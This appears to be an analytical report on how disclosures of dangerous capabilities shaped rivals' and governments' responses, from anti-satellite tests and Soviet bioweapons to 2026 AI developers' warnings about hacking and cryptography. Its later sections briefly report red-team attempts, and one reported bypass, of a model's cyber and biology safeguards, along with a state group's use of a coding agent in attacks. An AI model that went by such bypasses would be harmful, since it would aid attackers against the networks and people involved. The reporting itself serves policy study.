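In January 2007 China destroyed one of its old weather satellites with a missile and left more than 3,000 pieces of debris large enough to track. It gave no warning and confirmed the test only after twelve days. American intelligence had seen the preparations, but officials reportedly decided not to object beforehand because they doubted they could stop the test and did not want to reveal how they knew.

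Thirteen months later the United States shot down one of its own failing spy satellites. It announced the plan about a week in advance, explained that the satellite carried toxic fuel, and hit it at a low altitude so that most debris would soon fall to Earth. Many observers suspected that the real purpose was to respond to China's test. Both explanations could be right, and the public record doesn't settle the question. When India destroyed a satellite in 2019, its prime minister presented the test as proof that India had joined a small group of space powers.

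In November 2021 Russia destroyed an old satellite in a test, creating over 1,500 trackable fragments. The crew of the International Space Station, which included two Russians, had to take shelter. Five months later the United States promised not to carry out destructive tests of this kind with missiles fired from the ground, sea or air. In December 2022, 155 countries voted for a similar commitment at the United Nations, while China and Russia voted against it.

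American officials mentioned the Russian and Chinese tests when they announced the promise, so the connection is fairly strong. But the United States gave up little. It had shown in 2008 that it could hit a satellite, and it kept the missiles. It also depends heavily on satellites that debris could damage. A country that had never tested such a weapon would find the same promise harder to make, which may help explain why India abstained.

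### Routine notice of missile launches

Some disclosures are meant to keep a rival from reacting. Radar crews who see an unexpected missile have only minutes to decide whether it is an attack, so the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in May 1988 to notify each other before missile tests.

Each country must give at least 24 hours' notice before launching an intercontinental missile or a long-range missile from a submarine. The notice contains the planned date, the launch area and the area where the missile will come down. It is valid for four days, so a short delay doesn't require a new message. The two governments send notices through special centres in Washington and Moscow that operate around the clock.

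A rival learns almost nothing from a launch notice about how to copy or counter the missile, which may be why the 1988 agreement has lasted. Russia stopped taking part in New START in 2023 but said it would keep sending launch notices. In November 2024 it used the same channel to warn the United States about half an hour before it fired a new intermediate-range missile at Ukraine, although the agreement didn't cover that launch.

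Advance notice of a launch can prevent a false alarm only if it reaches the radar crews. On January 25, 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a research rocket from an island off northern Norway to study the northern lights. Norway had informed Russia and other countries weeks earlier. The message reached the Russian foreign ministry, but nobody passed it on to the crews of the early-warning radars. The rocket was bigger than those Norway usually launched, and the crews thought it might be a missile from an American submarine.

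The alarm reached President Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. The rocket fell into the sea near Spitsbergen about 24 minutes after launch. Some writers consider the episode one of the closest approaches to accidental nuclear war, while others think that Yeltsin exaggerated his part in it and that Russian officers soon saw that the rocket was heading away from Russia.

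The failure was that the letter did not get from the officials who received it to the people who had to act on it. Russia had no reason to doubt the letter, and the radars worked. The 1988 agreement would not have helped, because it did not cover Norway or research rockets. An incident channel for AI between the United States and China would need to solve the same problem of passing messages on to the people who must act on them.

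The benefit of launch notices is difficult to measure because nobody can know which of the many tests since 1988 would have caused an alarm without them. But notices take very little effort to send, so they don't need to prevent many false alarms to be worthwhile.

### Patterns and missing cases

| Disclosure | What the rival already knew | What the rival did next | Strength of the link |
|---|---|---|---|
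| American satellite plan, 1955 | Americans were interested in satellites | Approved Korolev's satellite | Fairly strong |
| Soviet hints about Sputnik, 1957 | A launch was likely that year | Kept to its own schedule | Strong evidence of no reaction |
| Gilpatric's speech, 1961 | Its own missile force was weak | Put missiles in Cuba the next year | Disputed |
| Stealth announcement, 1980 | Press reports since 1975 | Spent more on air defence | Moderate |
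| SDI, 1983 | Americans had long studied missile defence | Returned to talks, with little extra spending | Moderate for talks, weak for spending |
| Putin's speech, 2018 | Some of the weapons | Continued existing plans | Weak |
| Russian satellite test, 2021 | Russia was developing the weapon | Promised not to carry out such tests | Fairly strong |

Rivals seldom changed course because of an announcement alone. An announcement had the most effect when someone inside the rival government already wanted to act and could use it as an argument, as Korolev did in 1955 and Beria did after Truman's hydrogen bomb announcement. Even accurate warnings had little effect where no such person had enough influence, as in Washington before Sputnik.

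Rivals also responded to new weapons with weapons or countermeasures of their own more often than with restraint. The launch notices and the promise not to test weapons against satellites are exceptions. In both cases the countries shared a danger (accidental war in the first, debris in the second) and could reduce it without giving up a weapon or explaining how one worked.

These patterns come from a skewed sample. Jensen and colleagues warn that the historical record is uneven because states conceal or exaggerate their power (reposted by The Republic of Agora, 2024). Historians also have little reason to study a disclosure that everyone ignored, or one that led a rival to quietly abandon a plan.

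Less famous cases suggest what the famous ones may leave out. In 2014 the US Air Force revealed satellites that could watch other satellites in high orbit, partly to discourage attacks, but nobody can count how many attacks this prevented, if any. China revealed its DF-21D anti-ship missile gradually. Mahnken thought in 2020 that this had created doubt among China's adversaries without provoking a strong response. If he was right, gradual disclosures may cause less alarm than the famous cases suggest, because no single moment attracts much attention.

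Hidden weapons are even harder to include. The Soviet Union built Perimetr, a system intended to ensure nuclear retaliation even if its leaders were dead, and kept it secret for years. Other capabilities are still secret. A fairer test would take a complete list of secret programmes from some past period and compare those a government revealed with those it kept hidden, but only a government has such a list.

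## Biological threats and the side effects of warning

Chemical and biological weapons take less industry to make than bombers or missiles, and news about them can be useful even to people without an army. In three cases, a statement about such weapons may have encouraged someone to pursue them.

### A false lead on nerve gas

In 1959 the FBI arranged for a US Army sergeant, Joseph Cassidy, to play volleyball at a YMCA near the White House where a Soviet military intelligence officer also played. After six months the officer invited him to dinner. Cassidy spent the next two decades pretending to be a traitor, handing over secret documents that the Joint Chiefs of Staff had approved. The Joint Chiefs called the scheme Operation Shocker. The journalist David Wise told the story publicly in his 2000 book *Cassidy's Run* and in a C-SPAN interview that year.

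From 1962 to 1969 Cassidy worked at Edgewood Arsenal in Maryland, where the US Army developed nerve gas. Scientists there had made a very deadly compound but concluded that it was too unstable to use in a weapon. The Joint Chiefs agreed to let Cassidy pass the formula to the Soviets as if it were worth pursuing, hoping they would waste time and money on it.

The obvious risk was that Soviet chemists would succeed where the Americans had failed, or find something better while trying. The Soviet Union did develop a new family of nerve agents, which Wise described as ten times as powerful as anything in the American arsenal. According to Ramsay's *Cold War Stories*, Raymond Garthoff, a historian and former CIA analyst, told a conference at Princeton that the operation may have spurred the Soviets to make more lethal weapons. But Garthoff was referring to Wise's book, so his remark isn't independent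 evidence.

Wise conducted about 450 interviews, including many with Cassidy, which provide good evidence that the operation took place. The evidence for its effect is poor, because no published Soviet order or laboratory record connects the formula with a later weapon. American files might show what the Joint Chiefs expected and whether anyone warned them of the risk, but the US Army first told Wise that it had no record of the operation, then found the file and refused to release it.

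The Soviets also had better reasons to work on nerve gas. The United States was producing it in quantity in the 1960s. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) quotes a senior Soviet general who later recalled that his country could not concede superiority in chemical weapons and matched everything the Americans had. Armed forces with that policy would have had plenty of real weapons to copy without a decoy, though a decoy could certainly have fooled them.

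### Moscow's reading of Nixon's renunciation

On November 25, 1969, President Nixon announced that the United States would end its offensive biological weapons programme. American and foreign journalists watched the country destroy its stocks. At the end of 1971, Soviet leaders approved a massive expansion of their own programme, according to CISSM, a security research centre at the University of Maryland. They signed a treaty banning such weapons the following April. In Fudenberg and Koh's race models, by contrast, a firm that sees its rival stop may stop too.

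In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, led a delegation to former weapons laboratories that the Americans were converting to cancer research. He complained that the visit was superficial. Zilinskas and his co-author Milton Leitenberg later interviewed former Soviet weapons scientists. All of them had been required to attend briefings where the KGB told them that the Americans were still developing biological weapons. Some had found these briefings a crude appeal to patriotism.

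It is less clear that the people at the top believed this. Zilinskas thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence must have known that the American programme had ended but did not necessarily tell others. Soviet military intelligence often exaggerated American strength, which helped generals get money for the weapons they wanted. Moscow also had a long record of inventing stories about American germ warfare. CISSM (2013) notes that Central Committee papers from 1953 explain how Moscow's accusations during the Korean War were fraudulent. The distrust was therefore probably partly sincere and partly a convenient story told to subordinates.

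While the United States was publicly giving up biological weapons, its intelligence services were using double agents to suggest to the Soviets that it still had a secret programme. One of these agents was Dmitri Polyakov, a general in Soviet military intelligence. *Polyakov's Run* (Garthoff, 2000) described the deception, which coincided with a Soviet decision in January 1973 to intensify biological weapons work. Leitenberg and Zilinskas called the deception "a horrendous mistake", but concluded only that it may have reinforced a belief the Soviets already held (Federation of American Scientists, *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*). They also thought that Soviet officials had apparently increased production of one weapon because they wrongly believed the Americans were making it (Bangor Daily News, *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare*, 2012).

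The dates limit how much the deception can explain. A secret Soviet decree of August 1967 had already called for preparations to match the American chemical and biological programmes, which were then real. Garthoff could not obtain the decree and found only a reference to it in the index of a closed archive. The expansion came in 1971, before the decision of January 1973, so false reports that reached Moscow in 1972 could have enlarged the programme but not started the expansion. However, the Federation of American Scientists dates the deception to the late 1960s, so some false reports may have arrived in time to influence the decision to expand.

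Ambition inside the Soviet Union may explain more. Soviet biology was far behind the West because Stalin and Khrushchev had supported Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics. The biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov, who became a scientific adviser to the Politburo, wanted money to catch up. According to former colleagues, he said the party leadership would ignore an offer of ten new drugs but fully support one new weapon. General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing biological programme, had to defend it against officers who thought it unproductive and unnecessary for a country with nuclear weapons. Zilinskas believes Smirnov probably told them the Americans had merely moved their weapons work into companies and universities.

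Like Korolev with his satellite, Ovchinnikov and Smirnov already knew what they wanted, and they used the supposed American threat to argue for it. They had other arguments too, including the fear of war with China, whose huge population worried Soviet planners. Nixon's announcement may also have helped their opponents, who could point out that the United States had judged that biological weapons had little military use.

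American openness caused a different problem. In 1970 a US Army journal published an article speculating about future biological weapons. Zilinskas is sure that Smirnov saw it, and thinks Soviet officers would have taken it for official policy because their own journals rarely printed such things without approval, but he offers no document to prove this. The evidence is firmer that the Soviets learned from American weapons papers declassified in the 1970s, because one of their biological bomblets closely resembled a design in those papers. The United States could have renounced its weapons without publishing how they worked.

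Soviet files on the programme remain closed. Most of what outsiders know comes from civilian scientists who were not senior enough to learn why the leadership made its decisions. The treaty did not help either side check on the other, because American and Soviet negotiators had removed on-site verification from an earlier British draft. Inspections might have reassured Soviet officials who honestly doubted Nixon, but they could also have exposed the Soviet programme.

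### Al-Zawahiri's memorandum

After the American invasion of Afghanistan in 2001, a computer from Kabul turned out to contain al-Qaeda's correspondence about chemical and biological weapons. On April 15, 1999, the group's second-in-command, Ayman al-Zawahiri, had written to its military commander, Mohammed Atef, about a book he was reading on the subject. He said that their enemies had been thinking about such weapons since before the First World War, but that al-Qaeda had become aware of them only "when the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly expressing concern about how easy they were to make. According to the Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program*, which quotes the message, the two men started a weapons programme the next month with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000.

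Al-Zawahiri did not say which warnings he meant, but there had been many. In November 1997, for example, the US defence secretary, William Cohen, held up a bag of sugar on television to illustrate the threat from biological weapons.

This message is much better evidence of motive than anything from Moscow. Al-Zawahiri wrote it privately, at the time, to a colleague who would help him run the programme, and he had no obvious reason to give Western officials undeserved credit. Raphaeli says the computer was seized in a raid on al-Qaeda's offices in October 2001, while others say an American newspaper obtained it after the Taliban fell. The message could be genuine in either case.

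Even so, a leader's explanation of how he became interested can be wrong or incomplete. Harmouch (2026) attributes al-Qaeda's work to a long-standing ambition to acquire weapons of mass destruction, which Osama bin Laden called a religious duty. A former member testified in an American court in 2001 that the group had tried to buy uranium in Sudan in the early 1990s. A Japanese cult's 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway could also have drawn al-Qaeda's attention to such weapons without help from officials. Al-Zawahiri was reading a specialist book when he made the remark, so he was already interested.

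The warnings most plausibly steered an existing ambition towards a particular kind of weapon by suggesting that it was within the group's reach. This is an almost pure case of Bostrom's attention hazard, since al-Zawahiri credited the warnings with drawing attention to the weapons and then looked for methods in published books.

The suggestion that such weapons were easy to make seems to have misled al-Zawahiri. He chose an explosives expert known as Abu Khabab to head the programme, which claimed "significant progress" in its files within months, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Al Qaeda is said to focus again on WMD*. But al-Qaeda never carried out a biological attack. The public warnings also helped American officials argue for better defences, including a national stockpile of medicines that the government created in 1999. Officials might have made the same case to Congress and hospitals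 without telling a television audience how easy an attack would be.

### A warning about something nobody can build yet

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand, but life mostly uses one of them. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. In December 2024 the synthetic biologist Katarzyna Adamala and 37 co-authors warned in the journal *Science* that such an organism might escape the natural defences of people, animals and plants and spread around the world. Nobody had made one, and they thought doing so was at least a decade away and would require large investments. It could happen sooner if AI speeds up the research.

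They recommended that nobody pursue research aimed at creating mirror bacteria, and that funders make clear they would not pay for it, unless strong evidence emerged that the organisms would be safe. They did not ask chemists to stop making individual mirror-image molecules, which may be useful as medicines. Adamala had worked towards a mirror cell herself before giving up the goal, so readers could hardly dismiss the proposal as an attempt to restrict someone else's field.

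Other scientists quickly took up the warning. In February 2025 participants at a biotechnology conference in Asilomar, California, called on researchers not to create mirror life. Charitable donors supported a new organisation, the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, and researchers met in Paris and Manchester later that year to discuss the risks. They disagreed mainly about where research should stop, because some steps towards a mirror organism could also help chemists develop drugs.

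It is harder to tell how much funders changed their behaviour. A foundation can turn down a proposal without leaving a public record, and few people were asking for money to build mirror bacteria anyway.

UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee, whose advice does not bind member states, recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium in 2025. The British government's science office examined the subject, and the US National Academies began to study it. Rules were slower to follow, and in January 2026 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, which sets the Doomsday Clock, complained that countries had still not come up with a plan to deal with the danger.

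No public evidence through 2026 shows that the warning made any state more interested in building mirror bacteria. This is mildly encouraging, but two years is a short time. The Soviet Union expanded its biological programme in 1971, and the first scientist to defect from it reached the West only in 1989. Outside observers probably could not distinguish a government that started secret work on mirror life in 2025 from one that had ignored the subject.

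### Why the responses differed

Al-Qaeda could start acting on what it heard within weeks, even if it achieved little. Anyone who learned of mirror bacteria in 2024 would have needed many years and a lot of money to make one. A small group could not manage that, but the time and expense would not necessarily deter a government. Brezhnev and his colleagues approved their biological programme knowing that it might not produce results until the mid-1980s. AI developers who report that their models could help someone make a biological weapon have less time to spare, because users may already have access to a capable model.

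Adamala and her co-authors also proposed specific actions. A laboratory could drop a research goal, and a foundation could refuse to fund it, without giving up much, because hardly anyone had invested in the idea. The American warnings of the 1990s contained no proposal that al-Qaeda would have considered. But Nixon also proposed restraint and destroyed his country's biological weapons to support it, so a proposal is clearly not enough when the other side wants the weapon and nobody can check what it is doing.

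Moscow seems to have partly believed false reports of a secret American programme while doubting, or claiming to doubt, the true announcement that the programme had ended. Soviet generals had a financial reason to prefer the reports, which helped them ask for more money, while accepting the announcement might have lost them their budgets. The United States then undermined its announcement by contradicting it through double agents. Al-Qaeda was too ready to believe that biological weapons were easy to make. Believing a disclosure therefore makes an audience more likely to show restraint only if the disclosure gives it a reason to.

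These cases differ in too many ways to show which condition matters most. Operation Shocker was a deception, Nixon was announcing a policy, and American officials in the 1990s were not addressing al-Qaeda at all. A weapon that could kill its makers has no obvious use, which may also explain much of the response to mirror life. If building a mirror bacterium becomes much cheaper, or if partial steps towards it prove valuable in medicine, scientists and governments will have to give up more to follow the same advice.

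## How governments responded when AI developers warned them

AI developers who warn a government about a dangerous capability have usually built it already, unlike the scientists who warned about mirror bacteria. Officials can ask to test the capability, use it themselves or stop its release. Until 2026 the US government mostly limited itself to testing. That year it also negotiated to use one dangerous model and forced a company to withdraw two others.

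### Warnings before 2026

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write convincing paragraphs. OpenAI held back the full version, fearing that people would use it to mass-produce spam and fake news. It released larger versions in stages and published the full model that November, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI had also suggested that governments track the spread of such technology more systematically, but no government appears to have changed a rule as a result.

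In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US government's AI Safety Institute access to new models before and after release, according to SC Media's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST's AI Safety Institute*. Developers now had an office where they could report alarming results. The institute, part of the Commerce Department, later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

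Developers' warnings became more specific in 2025. In March, according to Transformer's *What AI companies want from Trump*, Anthropic urged the White House to build the capacity to assess any powerful model quickly for national security risks, while Google warned against "overbroad disclosure requirements". In May Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological or similar weapons. In June OpenAI said it expected its next models to be highly capable in biology, and in July it released one with similar precautions.

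The White House published an AI plan that July. It called for CAISI to evaluate the most capable models for national security risks, and for federally funded laboratories to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders. Both recommendations were consistent with the developers' warnings, but the previous administration had already adopted a DNA screening policy in 2024, so those warnings were at most one cause.

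### The Mythos briefings

Officials had other evidence about AI hacking before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the company's coding agent against about thirty organisations (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026, *Sovereign by necessity?*). The agent did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In March 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported that the best public models could complete more than half of a simulated attack on a company network. Eighteen months earlier, models had made almost no progress on the same simulation.

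Before the April announcement, Anthropic briefed CAISI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, on how people could use the model for attack and defence. A company official told Defense One that involving the government early had been a priority from the start (*Spy agencies eye new Anthropic AI model that spots cyber flaws*, 2026). Anthropic also offered to help officials evaluate the model, but Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* said it was unclear whether they were accepting the offer. Anthropic wrote in its report on the model that outside testers had included government organisations, but did not name them.

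Anthropic and the US government were already in a dispute. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In response, the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, and the White House ordered federal agencies to phase out its products. Anthropic was challenging the designation in court.

Even so, many agencies wanted the model. A person familiar with intelligence agencies' thinking told Defense One that they were interested in both securing their own code and finding weaknesses in networks. Morgan Adamski, a former executive director of US Cyber Command, expected a debate about this, because a flaw in an enemy's network may also exist in American ones. Similarly, teams in the nuclear war game that learned they had a cyber exploit planned to use it.

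By April 16 the White House was discussing terms on which agencies might use Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). One official reported progress with the White House but none with the Pentagon. A second accused Anthropic of "fear tactics" and of using the model "to find friendly ears in the government", and said the company was succeeding. This is good evidence that the disclosure had an effect, because the official disliked the result and had no reason to flatter Anthropic. The complaint also shows how hard it is to distinguish a warning from a sales pitch when a company is selling the capability it warns about.

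Anthropic continued its briefings, meeting the chief information officers of federal agencies on May 7 and 8 and members of the House Homeland Security Committee in mid-May, as Washington Technology reported in *Anthropic held cyberthreat briefings with agency CIOs last month* (2026). On June 2 Anthropic announced that it would add about 150 organisations to the roughly 50 in Project Glasswing, its restricted-access programme for defenders. It had worked on the expansion for several weeks with its partners, the security industry and the government.

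### A less hands-off administration

The Trump administration had until then preferred to leave AI companies alone. On May 11 the Los Angeles Times reported that Mythos had alarmed officials in Washington and Beijing, and that before Trump's visit to China they had discussed reviving talks on an emergency channel for AI. A senior administration official confirmed that the White House was interested in a channel but said its form was undecided.

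Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said he had urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue with China but had found little interest. "That's all changed in the past few weeks," he told the newspaper. Sullivan had long favoured these talks, so he may have been quick to see a change, but the administration's own remarks support his account. However, Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies still saw almost no support among American policymakers for formal talks with China on governing AI.

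In June an executive order created a standing process for the government to review frontier models before release, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. The same month a body representing the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned governments and businesses to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. "The timeline is not years, it is months," it wrote, as quoted in NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. The statement did not mention Anthropic or any other AI company.

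The timing suggests that the Mythos disclosure influenced the administration. The espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025 was an actual attack, yet the administration's attitude shifted only after Mythos, five months later. One likely reason is that officials didn't have to take Anthropic's word for it, because Microsoft, Apple and other large companies had joined Glasswing and could check the flaws in their own software. An announcement without partners or evidence might have achieved much less.

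### The directive against Mythos 5 and Fable 5

In early June Anthropic released Fable 5, its first Mythos-class model for the general public. When users asked about cybersecurity or biology, the service passed their questions to a weaker model. Mythos 5 was the same model with fewer safeguards, and Anthropic planned to offer it only to Glasswing partners.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours in total trying to defeat those safeguards in the weeks before launch. None found a universal jailbreak, a method of bypassing safeguards across a wide range of dangerous requests. When Anthropic released the model, it warned that someone would probably find one eventually.

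At 5:21 pm on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not quickly sort its users by nationality, so it cut off access for all users. Woodward and Rogoyski cite legal commentators who called this the first use of export controls against access to a running AI model. Earlier controls had covered chips and transfers of model weights, and officials had not generally treated remote use of American software from abroad as an export.

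The letter gave no specific reason, and accounts of the reason differ.

- Anthropic said the government had described, only verbally, a narrow bypass that amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor flaws that people already knew about. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could do as much without any bypass, Anthropic said.
- Woodward and Rogoyski, drawing on press and legal reports, describe a more serious failure, in which the bypass exposed the ability to find unknown flaws and write working attacks.
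- The single-source report about a group linked to China raised a different worry, which was who had gained access to the models.

The government has not published its evidence, so outsiders cannot settle the question. Anthropic had a strong commercial interest in the milder version because it had filed for a stock-market listing only weeks before. On July 1, Anthropic added that the directive had followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Amazon was a Glasswing partner and a major investor in Anthropic, so it had little obvious reason to exaggerate.

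If this account is right, another company's disclosure triggered the directive. Anthropic's own openness gave it little protection. Officials had tested the model, and the company had said publicly that jailbreaks were likely, yet the government responded to a jailbreak with the strongest measure it had ever taken against an AI company's operations. The people who ran the tests may not have talked to those who wrote the letter. A similar communication failure kept Norway's notice of a rocket launch from reaching Russia's radar crews in 1995.

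Anthropic had also justified releasing Fable 5 by citing the new safeguards. An official who believed both that justification and the April warning would naturally see a hole in the safeguards as an emergency.

The government relented in two steps. On June 26 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic could give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", but he kept the restrictions on Fable 5. Wingrove and Metz (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown had met Lutnick and other senior officials, while its chief executive, Dario Amodei, took a hands-off role that helped reduce friction. It was unclear what Anthropic had done to satisfy the officials. The government lifted the remaining controls around July 1, and Fable 5 returned with tighter safeguards. Amodei's hands-off role helped, which suggests that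 the earlier feud prolonged the dispute, whether or not it helped start it.

### OpenAI and the allies

The dispute soon changed the terms on which a competitor, OpenAI, could release GPT-5.6. On June 26 OpenAI said that, at the administration's request, it would first offer the model only to selected partners whom the US government had approved. Wingrove and Metz attribute the limits to government pressure and mention no failure of the model's safeguards. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that other leading developers have also let the government approve customers for their most advanced systems.

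By September OpenAI was announcing restrictions itself. It said its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cyber capability and that only trusted testers would get its strongest hacking abilities at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). OpenAI may have wanted these limits anyway, or it may have been avoiding a directive like Anthropic's. It was also preparing to go public, which gave it a reason to present its models as powerful and safe. A few days earlier, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies had warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026).

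Allied governments learned in June how much their access depended on Washington. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5, but the directive made no exception for Britain or any other ally. Businesses and government users in allied countries lost the models without warning. President Macron said publicly that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight. Even after July 1, Anthropic had to coordinate with the US government before offering Mythos 5 to Glasswing's international partners, so foreign organisations that wanted to use the model for defence needed approval from both Washington and Anthropic.

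Woodward and Rogoyski advise such countries to negotiate guarantees of access and to keep open-weight models as a fallback. They compare the situation with satellite navigation, where Europe paid for its own system, Galileo, partly because the United States could deny others GPS in a crisis. Allies that follow this advice will be reacting mainly to the directive, since a warning about hacking alone would have given them less reason to doubt their supplier.

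### A signature scheme withdrawn in a day

In late July Anthropic disclosed a capability to a different audience, cryptographers. HAWK was a digital signature scheme, a method that lets a computer check who sent a message or wrote a program. Its designers had entered it in a US government process to choose schemes that could withstand attacks by quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review.

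On July 28, 2026, Anthropic published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, which describes an attack that effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. Mythos Preview found the attack while working with one researcher. The model needed about 60 hours, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*, and roughly $100,000 of computing. HAWK's designers withdrew it the day after the attack was published.

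HAWK's designers could respond so quickly partly because the claim was easy to check. The cryptographer Matthew Green explained in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that the attack ran in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone could run the code and see whether it recovered the keys. The designers also had no users to persuade to switch, because nobody had yet built HAWK into a working product.

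At the same time, Anthropic published a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. The attack worked on seven rounds of scrambling, while the real cipher uses at least ten. Green noted that outsiders would find this result harder to verify. The attack did not endanger production systems, so nobody had to replace anything.

### Private reports about encryption

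Encryption protects internet data by relying on mathematical problems that computers can't solve in a reasonable time. RSA, for example, would fail if someone found a fast way to factor very large numbers. A powerful quantum computer could do this, so the US government has approved "post-quantum" standards that depend on different problems. In June 2026 Trump ordered agencies to move their most important systems to the new standards by 2030 for exchanging keys and by 2031 for signatures, and everything else by 2035.

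AI developers then gave the government another reason to hurry. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and protects military networks, that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the relevant mathematics. The companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. These private conversations had been going on since the summer, according to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026).

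On November 30 Anthropic published related but separate work. One paper described a quantum algorithm for the kind of problem behind two post-quantum standards, but the algorithm beat existing methods only for keys far larger than anyone uses. The company had shown drafts to outside cryptographers, according to its announcement, quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Tech Giants Back Government Push For Quantum-Safe Security* (2026). It had also shown the results to the US government. British officials later said these papers were not the discoveries worrying the Americans, according to IBTimes UK's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and AI Firms Issue Joint Statement Backing Post-Quantum Encryption*.

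Two days later the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". They saw no immediate and widespread threat. The NSA separately urged operators of classified and military networks to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that in its guidance the agency told them to find and remove several unapproved methods and suggested lengthening RSA keys to 3,072 bits as a stopgap. The NSA did not say that anyone had broken or weakened the methods it listed.

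Kovacs (2026) reported in *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* that British and Australian agencies also urged a faster transition. Eight large technology companies endorsed the American guidance. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's technical director, called the discovery "new" and "valid", according to Head Topics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*. He could hardly have vouched for it unless someone had shown British officials more than the public had seen. If so, at least one ally received better notice than in June.

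In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI said they had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models and had "promptly" told the government (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses did not affect the post-quantum standards, and both companies would move their own systems to post-quantum encryption in the first half of 2027 instead of several years later. According to OpenAI's copy of the statement, they had also restricted access to the findings and were withholding the methods and the exact dates of discovery. Without the dates, outsiders can't check how prompt the reports were.

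Rivals could still learn from the statements that AI models had found real weaknesses in encryption in use, and that these lay in the underlying mathematics and outside the new standards. In Bostrom's terms, the companies had controlled the data hazard but accepted some idea hazard, because they could hardly have persuaded thousands of organisations to replace their encryption without giving a reason.

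The public message was confusing. Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies plunged, shares in cybersecurity companies soared, and even specialists struggled to judge how serious the threat was. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) quotes an American official as saying, "People don't need to hoard food." The companies and the administration coordinated their December 5 statements to reduce alarm.

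### Did the companies pause their research?

On December 3 the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research. Any further work would go to a small, dedicated team that coordinated closely with the agency. The report relied on unnamed sources, and neither the NSA nor the companies had confirmed it by the next day (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*).

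Other accounts differ on whether the companies paused. VandeHei also reports a request to pause but found it unclear whether all the companies had complied. According to Faisal, The Information reported that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff in mid-November to stop using the company's AI on mathematical problems that could break cryptography, because a breakthrough could "melt the internet". The companies' joint statement did not mention a pause, but cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. In Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), the news agency AFP took this as apparent confirmation that the tests were continuing.

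These accounts could all be true. OpenAI could have stopped most of its researchers while a small team carried on, which would match what the NSA reportedly wanted. Anthropic could have continued testing under a similar arrangement or refused. Chen's instruction came at about the right time to be a response to the NSA, but none of these reports connects the two.

The NSA and the companies may also have been worried about different dangers. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials feared China would steal the research. A smaller team with better security would reduce that risk even if, as Goldwasser argued, other countries could eventually make the same discoveries on their own.

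Formal rules were still unsettled in early December. The agencies promised to keep working with Congress and industry, but their statement set no specific deadlines or technical requirements, as The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* noted. Trump had put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a superintelligence task force. Clayton called on the companies to act responsibly, as they had promised in an agreement with the White House.

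According to VandeHei, the NSA was examining unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and the administration had rejected or pulled back several. He compared this to a secret regulatory regime. He relies largely on private conversations and names none of the models, so his account is hard to check. If he is right, private disclosure has already given officials considerable power over releases, with no published standard for how they use it.

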